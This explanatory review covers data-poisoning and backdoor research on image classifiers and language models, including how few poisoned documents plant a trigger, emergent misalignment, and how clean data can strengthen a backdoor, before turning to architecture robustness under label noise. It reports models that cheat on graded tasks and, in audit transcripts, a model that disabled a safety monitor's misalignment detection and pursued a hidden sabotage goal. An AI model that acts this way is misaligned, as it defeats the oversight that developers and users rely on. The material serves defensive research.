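Accidental label noise usually lowers accuracy at least a little, so a network's owner has some chance of noticing it. An attacker who plants training data can avoid this drop, and has reason to, because the attacker wants the network to pass its owner's tests. Experiments since 2017 have produced many networks that keep high ordinary accuracy despite planted data. This is possible because errors confined to rare inputs can lower overall accuracy only slightly.

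### Backdoors in image classifiers

In *BadNets*, an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it does well on a private validation set. The attacker trains the architecture the user asked for, but adds marked copies of some training images with labels the attacker chose. The marks were a few bright pixels on MNIST digits and a small sticker on photographs of US traffic signs.

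| Attack | Honest network, unmarked images | Backdoored network, unmarked images | Backdoored network, marked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each digit as the next one | 99.50% | 99.52% | at most 0.6% |
| Read stop signs as speed limits (yellow square) | 90.0% | 89.3% | at most 9.7% |
| Read stop signs as speed limits (bomb) | 90.0% | 87.1% | at most 5.8% |
| Read stop signs as speed limits (flower) | 90.0% | 90.2% | at most 6.3% |
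| Read any sign wrongly (yellow square) | 90.0% | 86.4% | 1.3% |

(All figures are accuracies. "At most" means the share of marked images that did not get the attacker's answer.)

On unmarked digit images, the backdoored network was very slightly more accurate than one trained on clean data. A network trained on clean data still classified 82.0% of signs with the yellow square correctly, so the square explains only a small part of the backdoored network's fall to 1.3%. When Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with a confidence of 0.95, so the error could not be detected from its confidence either.

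The planted data reduced accuracy on some unmarked images more than the averages suggest. With the bomb sticker, average accuracy on unmarked images fell by 2.9 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. An owner who compared each class's accuracy with that of a network trained on clean data would have noticed this drop, though it could have had an innocent cause.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of a backdoored US network and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy on unmarked signs was 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for an equivalent network without the backdoor. On marked signs, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The attacker could lower accuracy on marked signs to 45.1% by amplifying the neurons that responded to the sticker before handing the network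 over, but this also lowered accuracy on unmarked signs to 68.3%.

The attacker in these experiments controlled the whole training process and could adjust its settings until the attack worked. An attacker who can only post text online and wait for a developer to collect it has much less control. Most later work concerns this weaker kind of attacker.

### Medical misinformation in training text

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated a data-poisoning attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. They replaced a small share of the text with machine-written medical articles containing harmful errors. Anyone who asked about the affected subjects could receive a bad answer, because the attack did not depend on a trigger in the prompt.

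The main models in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 31 billion tokens (words and word fragments). According to the paper's supplement, misinformation made up 0.5% or 1% of their training text. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content both on the medical subjects the attack had targeted and on others it had not.

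The researchers then looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that did harm. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. To measure harm, they had the models continue short phrases and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. The phrases were plain openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment", although *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls them adversarial.

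The poisoned models matched the clean ones on standard benchmarks, including MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, and four other tests of medical knowledge. These tests covered the same subject as the attack, so they should have been much more likely to catch the problem than the validation sets in *BadNets*. But they were multiple choice, and the harm appeared in free text. A few thousand questions about all of medicine may also include very few about any one vaccine.

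Another explanation is that language models this small, trained on general text, probably score only slightly above chance on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these benchmarks can miss poisoning, but weaker evidence that they would miss it in a model good enough for a hospital to consider using.

### How many poisoned documents are needed

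Alber and colleagues give their dose as a share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this share determines an attack's success and found that it did not for the attack they studied. If it did, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant proportionally more.

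Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

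One hundred planted documents were not enough to teach the backdoor to a model of any size. With 250, models of every size learned it, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, because the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

To test a different behaviour, switching from English to German, the group continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. The group also ran one of these backdoored models on eight common reasoning and language benchmarks. The largest change from the clean model was a loss of one percentage point, and the average change was less than a tenth of a point.

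Souly and colleagues chose backdoors that produce gibberish or an unexpected change of language because these effects are easy to measure during pretraining. Both are obvious and fairly harmless. A backdoor that makes a model obey dangerous requests is hard to test at that stage because a pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse them. More complex behaviours, such as sabotage by an AI agent in particular circumstances, may need more examples, and the study does not establish how many.

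The study also does not show that the backdoors would reach users. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the pretraining attacks did not persist through the post-training that the researchers tried. They call the wider evidence on persistence inconclusive.

The researchers came closest to planting a dangerous behaviour when they used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and separately GPT-3.5-turbo, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its benchmark results were similar to those of a model fine-tuned without poisoned data.

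Other studies suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not always constant. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that changed a model's attitudes, in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. It concludes that the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data. On its own, that comparison could also fit an attack whose effect had levelled off before 2,000 examples, but it is a reason not to apply the figure of 250 to other attacks. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible.

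### Emergent misalignment

The attacks above taught models roughly what the planted data contained, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that narrow training data could also change behaviour far outside its subject. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers containing code with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In one example retold in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it suggested that a bored user take random expired medicines. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

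*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in comparison runs where the training code was secure, or where it was insecure but presented as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. A plausible explanation is that the model learned what kind of assistant would give someone dangerous code without a warning, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

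Later research fits this reading. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in other conditions, including reinforcement learning, and traced it mainly to a pattern of internal activity that they call a toxic persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) found that a model can learn to confine its misbehavior to the narrow subject, but only if training includes an extra penalty. Without the penalty, training tends to produce general misalignment, which reaches a lower loss.

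Sometimes the effects spread less widely. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

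Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour outside the training subject, but it is harder to tell what happens to capability. Researchers usually report a misalignment rate, the share of answers to a set of open questions that a judge rates as misaligned. A model that fine-tuning has damaged can also give bad answers, so this rate alone does not establish that capability scores stayed level, as they did in the backdoor experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes this objection and proposes a benchmark that adds capability tests and compares each model with one fine-tuned on matching harmless data.

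### When clean data strengthens the poison

Diluting suspect data with good data is an obvious response, but it can make the problem worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples that had little effect on their own produced a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind.

In the main experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a filter removed any response that was not a list of whole numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

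The same thing happened with three other kinds of planted data. The first was a set of obsolete bird names, which can lead a model to write like somebody from the 19th century. The second was a set of answers that gamed a grading rule, each paired with a prompt that asked the model to game it. Developers use such prompts in the hope that the model will game the rule only when asked. The third was a set of marked MNIST digits labeled 7, used to train a classifier.

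| Behaviour | Poison alone, with trigger | Poison and clean data, with trigger | Poison and clean data, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | low |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Reads 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

(The first three rows are for the language model Qwen3-8B. In the third, clean examples replaced some of the poisoned ones, so the total stayed the same.)

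In the last row, the poisoned digits were 0 to 4, and marked images of those digits were almost always classified as 7, with or without the clean data. The clean data changed whether the mark also worked on digits that had never carried it in training. Testing only those other digits would have made the poison alone look weak, though it was far from harmless.

Extra training does not explain the results. The language model still gave no German answers when it was trained only on the poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture had received. With 20 times as many poisoned lists, it answered in German at most 4% of the time. Adding correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s to the image data, instead of clean 0s to 4s, lowered the error from 9.8% to 6.2%.

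#### Why contrast matters

In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task always appear together, so the data doesn't show which one the behaviour depends on. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the network links the behaviour to the task, because the task is a much larger part of the input and learning that link takes a smaller adjustment. Ordinary questions don't involve that task, so the behaviour doesn't appear in the answers. If the training data also includes clean examples of the same task without the behaviour, only the trigger predicts the behaviour.

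They express the idea as a small regression model. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure the resistance to attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, with $a$ much smaller than $c$. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

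$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

With their illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, $L$ is $1/(1+0.3+30)$, or about 0.03, for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 0.76. If the added data are unrelated, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at about 0.03.

The formula reproduces the general shape of the results but is incomplete. In one of the two language models, enough poisoned lists created the backdoor without any clean data, which the formula does not allow. The training algorithm also mattered, and the German backdoor did not form with plain gradient descent. Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, mostly with a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, so nobody yet knows how common the effect is in large-scale training.

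#### What this means for dilution

Under uniform label noise, clean examples help because they outnumber mislabeled examples with similar inputs. A trigger prevents this correction because the network can fit both the clean and the planted examples by treating inputs with and without the trigger differently. More clean data makes that distinction easier to learn.

Partial cleaning could therefore make the unwanted behaviour more common. When Clarke and colleagues held the training set at 30,000 lists, German answers were absent if all or none of the lists were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% of answers when 30% were. Replacing 70% of a fully poisoned set with matching clean data would thus have taken German answers from zero to that peak. Removing nearly all of the poisoned lists does work, since Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of them to learn the behaviour even with 100,000 clean ones.

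The kind of clean data also matters. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers prevented the German backdoor, while replacing half only weakened it. In the experiment on misaligned answers, general instructions still raised the rate to 9.7%, while mathematics problems left it at 6.0%, slightly below the rate with poisoned data alone. Unrelated data looks safer for dilution than closely matched data, but a model's owner usually wants more data of the kind the model is supposed to learn from.

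These results contradict Souly and colleagues less directly than they may seem to. Their fine-tuning sets always contained one refused harmful request for every answered poisoned request, so the contrast was already present. The clean data they varied consisted of ordinary harmless instructions, which the formula predicts would add little.

Clean data can also repair a model, though sometimes only partly. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment in a model with emergent misalignment. However, Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which such repairs stopped bad behaviour on ordinary prompts but not on prompts resembling the original training data, so a repair needs to be tested on both kinds of prompt.

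### What defenders can measure instead

Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. This is the right measure, but it requires knowing the trigger, which a defender rarely does. Testing with a similar prompt only sometimes reveals the backdoor. In the experiment on misaligned answers, a prompt that resembled the trigger raised the rate from 5.0% in the untrained model to between 9.5% and 10.7%, enough to make a tester suspicious. But similar-looking phrases usually did not set off the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

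Screening the training data is the natural alternative, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes how to predict misalignment from a dataset and flag the rows responsible, by considering whether many rows like a given one would contribute. The experiments with clean data show that this method can miss harm, because the harm may depend on other rows that are unlike the suspect one and harmless in themselves. For the same reason, a trial run on a suspect batch should include the data that will accompany it in the real training run. Clarke and colleagues also propose removing names, templates and other marks of origin before mixing sources, so that they can't act as triggers, but they have not tested this as a defence.

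Checking a model's output can catch errors without finding their cause. Alber and colleagues extracted medical claims from each answer and compared them with a database of about 416,000 known relationships between medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of flagged passages that were harmful, was 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags wherever harmful answers are rarer than in the test. For example, if half the test passages were harmful, about four flags in five would be false alarms in a setting where only 5% of answers are harmful. The method also works only in fields that have such a database.

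Behavioural audits are broader, with an auditor, often another AI system, questioning a model across many situations to look for signs of hidden aims. Anthropic gives transcripts of audits that exposed overt sabotage. In one, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor instead disabled the monitor's detection of misalignment. In another, a model deciding whether to carry out an unauthorised deployment referred in its reasoning to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Such openness makes a model easier to catch, and most defenders cannot count on it. Anthropic says the main limitation of the work is its focus on overt sabotage, and suggests testing subtler kinds, such as deliberate underperformance.

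## Experiments comparing architectures trained on bad data

If some architectures withstand bad data better than others, developers could protect a network by choosing its architecture, without first finding the bad examples. Most experiments on this question use label noise and measure only accuracy. Architecture affects the results, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the task, the kind of noise and the size of the network. The ranking of architectures can also depend on how resistance is measured.

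### Matching the architecture to the task

In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) propose that a network resists label noise if its architecture suits the true task better than it suits the noise. They measure resistance by the test accuracy of a linear model, or probe, rather than that of the network itself. They fit the probe on a small set of clean labels to predict the right answer from the network's representation, the values that one of its last layers computes for each input.

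To define how well an architecture suits a task, they split the task $f$ into steps $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and the network into matching modules $\mathcal N_1,\dots,\mathcal N_n$. Let $M(f_j,\mathcal N_j)$ be the number of examples that module $j$ needs to learn step $j$ to within an error $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{Alignment}(\mathcal N,f)=\max_j M(f_j,\mathcal N_j)$$

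A lower number means a better match. An architecture matches a task well if none of its modules has to learn a step that takes many examples.

Li and colleagues prove their hypothesis only for a simplified case, in which the true and wrong labels depend on the same features of the input, $h(x)$. The true label must be a linear function of these features, while the wrong label can be any function of them. For example, if the labels "dog" and "cat" are swapped, a network still has to tell dogs from cats to reproduce either set of labels. They show that if the architecture suits the task and there are enough training examples, some training method keeps the probe's error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also assume that small changes in the data change the learned functions only slightly, and that there are more clean examples than dimensions in the representation.

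The theorem's strongest assumption is that the modules learn one after another, each using the correct output of its own step as its label. Wrong labels therefore never reach the modules that compute $h(x)$, so the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. Ordinary training adjusts all the layers at once using the final labels, right or wrong. The experiments provide most of the support for the hypothesis.

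#### A graph task in which every label has an error

One experiment uses graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The network must find the maximum degree, the number of connections of the best-connected node. For a graph $G$ in which node $u$ has neighbours $N(u)$, the answer is

$$f(G)=\max_{u\in G}\ \sum_{v\in N(u)}1$$

Li and colleagues chose a network with the same form:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_2\Bigl(\max_{u\in G}\ \sum_{v\in N(u)}\mathrm{MLP}_1(h_u,h_v)\Bigr)$$

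$\mathrm{MLP}_1$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_2$ are small fully connected networks, and $h_u$ describes node $u$. The architecture already computes the sum and the maximum, so $\mathrm{MLP}_1$ only has to learn to output 1, and $\mathrm{MLP}_2$ only has to learn to pass the result on.

The researchers then added a random error to every training label, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10. If the best-connected node has 40 connections, its label is 50 on average, so a network that learned this pattern would overestimate the node's degree by 25%. The trained network had a large test error, but a linear probe fitted with 10% clean labels had an average error below 5%, because the representation still tracked the true degree and the probe could remove the shift.

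This noise is mild, even though it affects every label. The errors don't depend on the graph, so they average out to a constant, and subtracting 10 from the answers would correct most of the damage. When the errors averaged zero, the network's answers were accurate without a probe.

With random weights and no training, the same architecture gave a probe error of 12.7%, compared with 0.37% after training on clean labels. Much of the probe's success therefore comes from the architecture itself.

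#### Noise that another architecture can learn

In a second graph task, the correct label was the largest number attached to any node, and the wrong labels gave the maximum degree instead. All three architectures had large test errors when most labels were wrong. The probe reduced the error by factors of about 10 and 1,000 for the two architectures that suit the true task. It barely helped the third, which is built to sum over neighbours and suits the wrong labels better.

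DeepSet, one of the successful architectures, ignores edges and so cannot compute the degree. With random weights, its probe error was already about 0.00005%, while the untrained summing network's was 54%. DeepSet's good score is therefore evidence that its architecture preserves the answer, but little evidence of what it learned from noisy labels.

### Photographs and a coloured pixel

Li and colleagues compared a four-layer fully connected network with two convolutional networks, one with nine layers and the other an 18-layer ResNet. Convolutions suit photographs, so under the hypothesis the convolutional networks should have the advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To reverse the advantage, the researchers added one pink pixel to each CIFAR-10 photograph and used its position as the label. The fully connected network needed far fewer examples to learn this task. In one version of the task,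 the researchers replaced some of the position labels with labels for the object in the photograph.

They also tested DivideMix, then a leading method for noisy labels, which treats examples with unreliable labels as unlabelled.

| Task and noise | Network | Ordinary training | DivideMix | Probe after DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | Fully connected | 32.5% | 34.4% | 38.8% |
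| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | ResNet | 27.3% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% flipped | ResNet | 7.4% | 0.2% | 76.1% |
| Pixel task, 75% object labels | Fully connected | 60.2% | 45.6% | 100.0% |
| Pixel task, 75% object labels | Nine-layer convolutional | 27.0% | 10.5% | 15.0% |

(All figures are test accuracies. The flipped labels in CIFAR-100 move each image to the next class in the list.)

In the CIFAR-10 rows, DivideMix raised the ResNet's accuracy by 66 points and the fully connected network's by only 2. A developer who tested the method on one architecture could easily misjudge its value for another. In the pixel task with object labels, DivideMix made both networks worse, and the convolutional network's accuracy fell nearly to chance.

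The network had very low accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 80% of labels flipped because the most common label for images of each class was the next class, and DivideMix helped the network learn that pattern. The representation still separated the classes well, so a probe trained with 50 clean labels per class could identify them correctly. The probe reached 76.1% accuracy, close to the 77.1% that the network reached when trained on clean labels.

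The fully connected network had higher ordinary accuracy than the ResNet at 80% uniform noise, although the ResNet was far ahead at 20% noise (84.4% against 51.8%). This is probably because the ResNet memorised the noisy labels. Uniform noise here replaces a label with a random draw from all ten classes, including the correct one, so 80% noise means a flip rate of $p = 0.8\times0.9=0.72$. If a network that memorises its labels repeats the same errors on new images, as Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture, its accuracy should be about $1-p$. For noise levels of 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, that predicts 82%, 55%, 28% and 19%. The ResNet's accuracies were 84.4%, 58.5%, 27.3% and 17.2%, so it seems to have reproduced the label noise almost exactly.

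The probe gives the opposite ranking at most noise levels, with the convolutional networks ahead on photographs and the fully connected network ahead on the pixel task. These results support the hypothesis, but the networks also differ in depth and size, so how well each one matches the task may not be the only cause. The photograph results also fit a simpler hypothesis, that an architecture which learns better from clean labels also learns better from noisy ones.

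The pixel task shows the limits of the probe. When every training label identified the object, the fully connected network's probe still found the pixel's position with 99.7% accuracy. The labels did not contain the position, so the network could hardly have learned it from them; the representation had preserved it. A good probe score shows that clean labels could repair the network, but without that repair, the network was right only 10% of the time.

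On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs, an estimated 38.5% of them mislabeled, DivideMix alone reached 74.8% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole network on about 50,000 verified images raised this to 80.5%, close to the best competing method.

### Width and the peak in test error

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, each for 4,000 passes through the training set. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which a network could just fit its training set, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

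More label noise made the peak in test error higher and moved it to wider networks, because wrong labels are harder to fit. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, test error levelled off near that width instead of peaking. However, a peak appeared on CIFAR-100 without any added noise, so label noise is not essential for a peak to occur.

Linear regression shows why fitting the data only just is dangerous. Suppose a model has $P$ parameters and $n$ training examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, and the labels contain random errors of variance $\sigma^2$. If a model with spare parameters uses the smallest weights that fit the data, these errors add on average

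$$\sigma^2\,\frac{P}{n-P-1}\ \ (P<n-1)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{P-n-1}\ \ (P>n+1)$$

to the squared test error. With 100 examples, the addition is $1.0\,\sigma^2$ for 50 parameters, $10\,\sigma^2$ for 90, $11\,\sigma^2$ for 110 and only $0.11\,\sigma^2$ for 1,000. Near $P=n$ there is essentially one way to fit the data, and it requires extreme weights. With many more parameters there are many ways, and some of them absorb the errors without much effect elsewhere.

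Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deep networks, but they do not establish the mechanism. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) derives a term for neural networks that also grows with label noise and becomes very large near the same threshold. A suitable penalty on the weights keeps this term smaller, which explains why regularisation can shrink or remove the peak.

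The threshold depends on the training procedure and the data as well as on width. Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number, so a wide network can pass through the peak in test error during a single run, with the error falling, rising and falling again. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, makes the training set harder to fit and moves the peak to wider networks. A ranking of widths therefore holds only for a given dataset and training procedure.

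Label noise can reverse the ranking of two architectures. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) found that ResNets beat plain convolutional networks at intermediate widths. With label noise added, the widest plain networks beat the ResNets by 5% in test accuracy.

Changing a network's width also has effects that test error doesn't measure. According to *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), in networks near the interpolation threshold, the loss rises quickly as the input moves away from a training example, especially a mislabelled one. Much larger networks give the same label across a wider region around each example. They are therefore less sensitive to small changes in the input, but when they memorise a wrong label, they also give it to more of the surrounding inputs.

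### When large networks keep training

Earlier experiments found that networks fit real patterns first and then lose accuracy as they memorise wrong labels, which is the usual reason to stop training early. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) tested whether this depends on the architecture. Networks learned to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled photos and 1,400 photos of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The paper compared networks with about 1, 10 and 100 parameters per training image.

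As expected, the error of small or shallow networks on new images of cats and dogs rose late in training. The error of larger and deeper networks hardly rose, even after they had fitted every random label. It also hardly rose for five convolutional architectures with about 2.7 million parameters each, trained with a more usual recipe. Their test errors differed, so architecture mattered even at the same size, but none gained much from stopping training early.

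Random labels on cars might not make networks much worse at recognizing cats and dogs, so the researchers repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs. The large networks again stayed close to their best accuracy with the usual training recipe, but some became noticeably less accurate with a simpler one.

The noise may still have done harm, because the experiment compares each network with its own earlier best, which may already be worse than training on clean labels would give. Test error at the end of training varied substantially with the share of random labels. The loss also kept falling after the networks had fitted all the random labels, so their calibration may have worsened, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured only errors.

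They prove that continued training can be best in a simpler model, a kernel method, which predicts from fixed similarities between inputs. Let $b$ be the strength of the non-linear part of the similarity measure relative to its linear part, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of random labels. When the true rule is linear and the dataset is large and high-dimensional, accuracy keeps improving to the end of training if

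$$b\ \ge\ \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1$$

Below this limit, which is about 1.5 for 20% random labels and 5.3 for 50%, stopping training early reduces error. The linear part learns the rule and the non-linear part fits the exceptions, so noisier data needs a stronger non-linear part. A fully trained kernel exactly at the limit has the lowest error that any kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time. The proof does not explain how deep networks come to behave similarly.

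### Convolutional networks and transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compare every patch with every other, while convolutional networks start with small neighbourhoods of pixels. Results differ across studies comparing the two under label noise, largely because the studies use different pretraining.

In the fairest test without pretraining, neither ResNets nor vision transformers were clearly better. Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise*, trained a ResNet and two sizes of vision transformer from scratch on medical images at flip rates from 0 to 0.9. On about 27,000 chest X-rays, the two architectures did equally well. On 100,000 tissue images, the ResNet was more accurate, and its lead over the smaller transformer was statistically significant at flip rates from 0.5 to 0.8. The larger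 transformer lost accuracy late in training, which suggests it was memorising wrong labels.

Khanal and colleagues then pretrained the transformers to fill in hidden parts of the same images. This step uses no labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it. The pretraining made the transformers considerably more accurate, especially on tissue samples with many wrong labels. The researchers did not pretrain the ResNet this way, so the improvement is evidence that pretraining helps, not that transformers are better than the ResNet.

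By contrast, Mots'oehli and Baek (2025) report in *GCI-ViTAL* that transformers beat convolutional networks, particularly with noisy labels. They fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet and deliberately did little tuning of the settings. The result is useful for choosing among ready-made models, but it does not establish that the transformer architecture would do better with the same pretraining, size and training recipe.

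The training recipe alone can make architectures appear to differ. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a comparison in which a transformer was more robust to adversarial inputs than a ResNet of similar size, but not once both used the transformer's training recipe. The transformer did keep an advantage on unfamiliar images. Khanal and colleagues used different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes for the two types of network, so even their comparison of models trained from scratch could partly reflect the recipe.

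Differences in the amount of training data can also confound comparisons between architectures. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), adding ten wrongly labelled examples for every 100 correct ones lowered a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.0% to 77.3%. Wrong labels had almost no effect on a vision transformer trained from scratch on 1.28 million ImageNet images. The paper attributes this to the large number of correct examples. Because both the dataset and the architecture differed, the result is not evidence that transformers are more robust.

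#### Rankings within the transformer family

In *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025) report a trust measure as well as accuracy, which few comparisons do. They fine-tuned seven transformers on CIFAR-10 at noise rates from 0 to 90%. Four were ordinary vision transformers (ViT), in base (B) and large (L) sizes with patches 16 or 32 pixels wide. The other three were Swin transformers, which compare patches within shifting windows. The trust measure is the Brier score, calculated over all ten classes.

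| Model | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 90% noise | Loss in points | Brier score, 90% noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 94.6% | 72.8% | 21.9 | 0.649 |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.2% | 67.0% | 27.3 | 0.674 |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.6% | 68.9% | 23.7 | 0.681 |
| ViT-B/32 | 88.3% | 66.7% | 21.6 | 0.689 |
| SwinV2-B | 90.1% | 73.4% | 16.7 | 0.687 |
| SwinV2-S | 89.4% | 73.1% | 16.3 | 0.688 |
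| SwinV2-T | 84.9% | 65.9% | 18.9 | 0.711 |

At 90% noise, SwinV2-B is the most accurate, ViT-L/32 has the best Brier score, and SwinV2-S has lost the least accuracy, so any of the three could be called the most robust. The study concludes that Swin transformers are less robust than ordinary ones, which fits their lower accuracy at low and moderate noise but not their smaller drops in accuracy.

Larger models are not always more accurate when trained on noisy labels. ViT-L/16 is more accurate than ViT-B/16 up to 80% noise but less accurate at 90%. On CIFAR-100, though, the advantage of a larger model can outweigh a great deal of noise. ViT-L/32 reached 64.9% accuracy with 70% noise, while ViT-B/32 reached only 62.2% with clean labels.

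The accuracies at 90% noise probably come largely from ImageNet pretraining and a clean starting set. All seven models had trained on ImageNet, and Mots'oehli and colleagues started each one with 1,024 correctly labelled images. If the noise rate here means the share of labels changed to a wrong class, uniform noise at 90% in ten classes leaves nothing to learn from the noisy labels.

In *Why noise-robust training fails for frozen vision models*, Li and Wang (2026) tested eight methods for training on mislabelled data. They used pretrained networks whose weights stayed fixed, under 150 combinations of medical dataset, network and noise. No method was best in every combination, and the choice of method could change performance by up to 18.8 percentage points. Many of these methods assume that mislabelled examples have a higher loss than clean ones, but when some labelling errors were more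 common than others, the losses of the two groups overlapped by more than half.

### Why computed trust scores give a different ranking

The computed trust scores rank architectures differently from these experiments. DeepTrust gives a network with one hidden layer a higher score than deeper ones at every level of damage, whereas in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments the deeper networks were more robust to random labels. DeepTrust and PaTAS both tend to give wider networks slightly higher scores, with no dip at the width where test error peaks. The networks, datasets and training times differ, so these results do not directly contradict each other. A fair test would compare the trust scores, test accuracy and probe results for the same networks.

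No ranking based on layout alone could be right for both tasks, because the fully connected network did better on the pixel task and the convolutional ones did better on photographs. A score would need information about the task, and neither system uses any beyond the labels and the opinions about them.

Such a score also cannot show that a particular network has learned the right thing. Suppose a developer wants a network that recognises objects, but the training labels give the position of the pink pixel instead. One copy of a convolutional network trains on this set, and another trains on the same photographs with correct object labels. Both copies fit their labels, and the developer, unaware of the mistake, fully trusts both sets. DeepTrust would give the copies nearly the same score, because they have the same layout, the same opinions about their data and the same share of outputs that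 match the labels. The gradients that PaTAS uses would not separate them either, because both copies fit their labels. Checking their answers on 20 photographs by hand would reveal the difference, because the copy trained on pixel positions would get only about two objects right.

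## Audits of benchmarks and studies of systems in use

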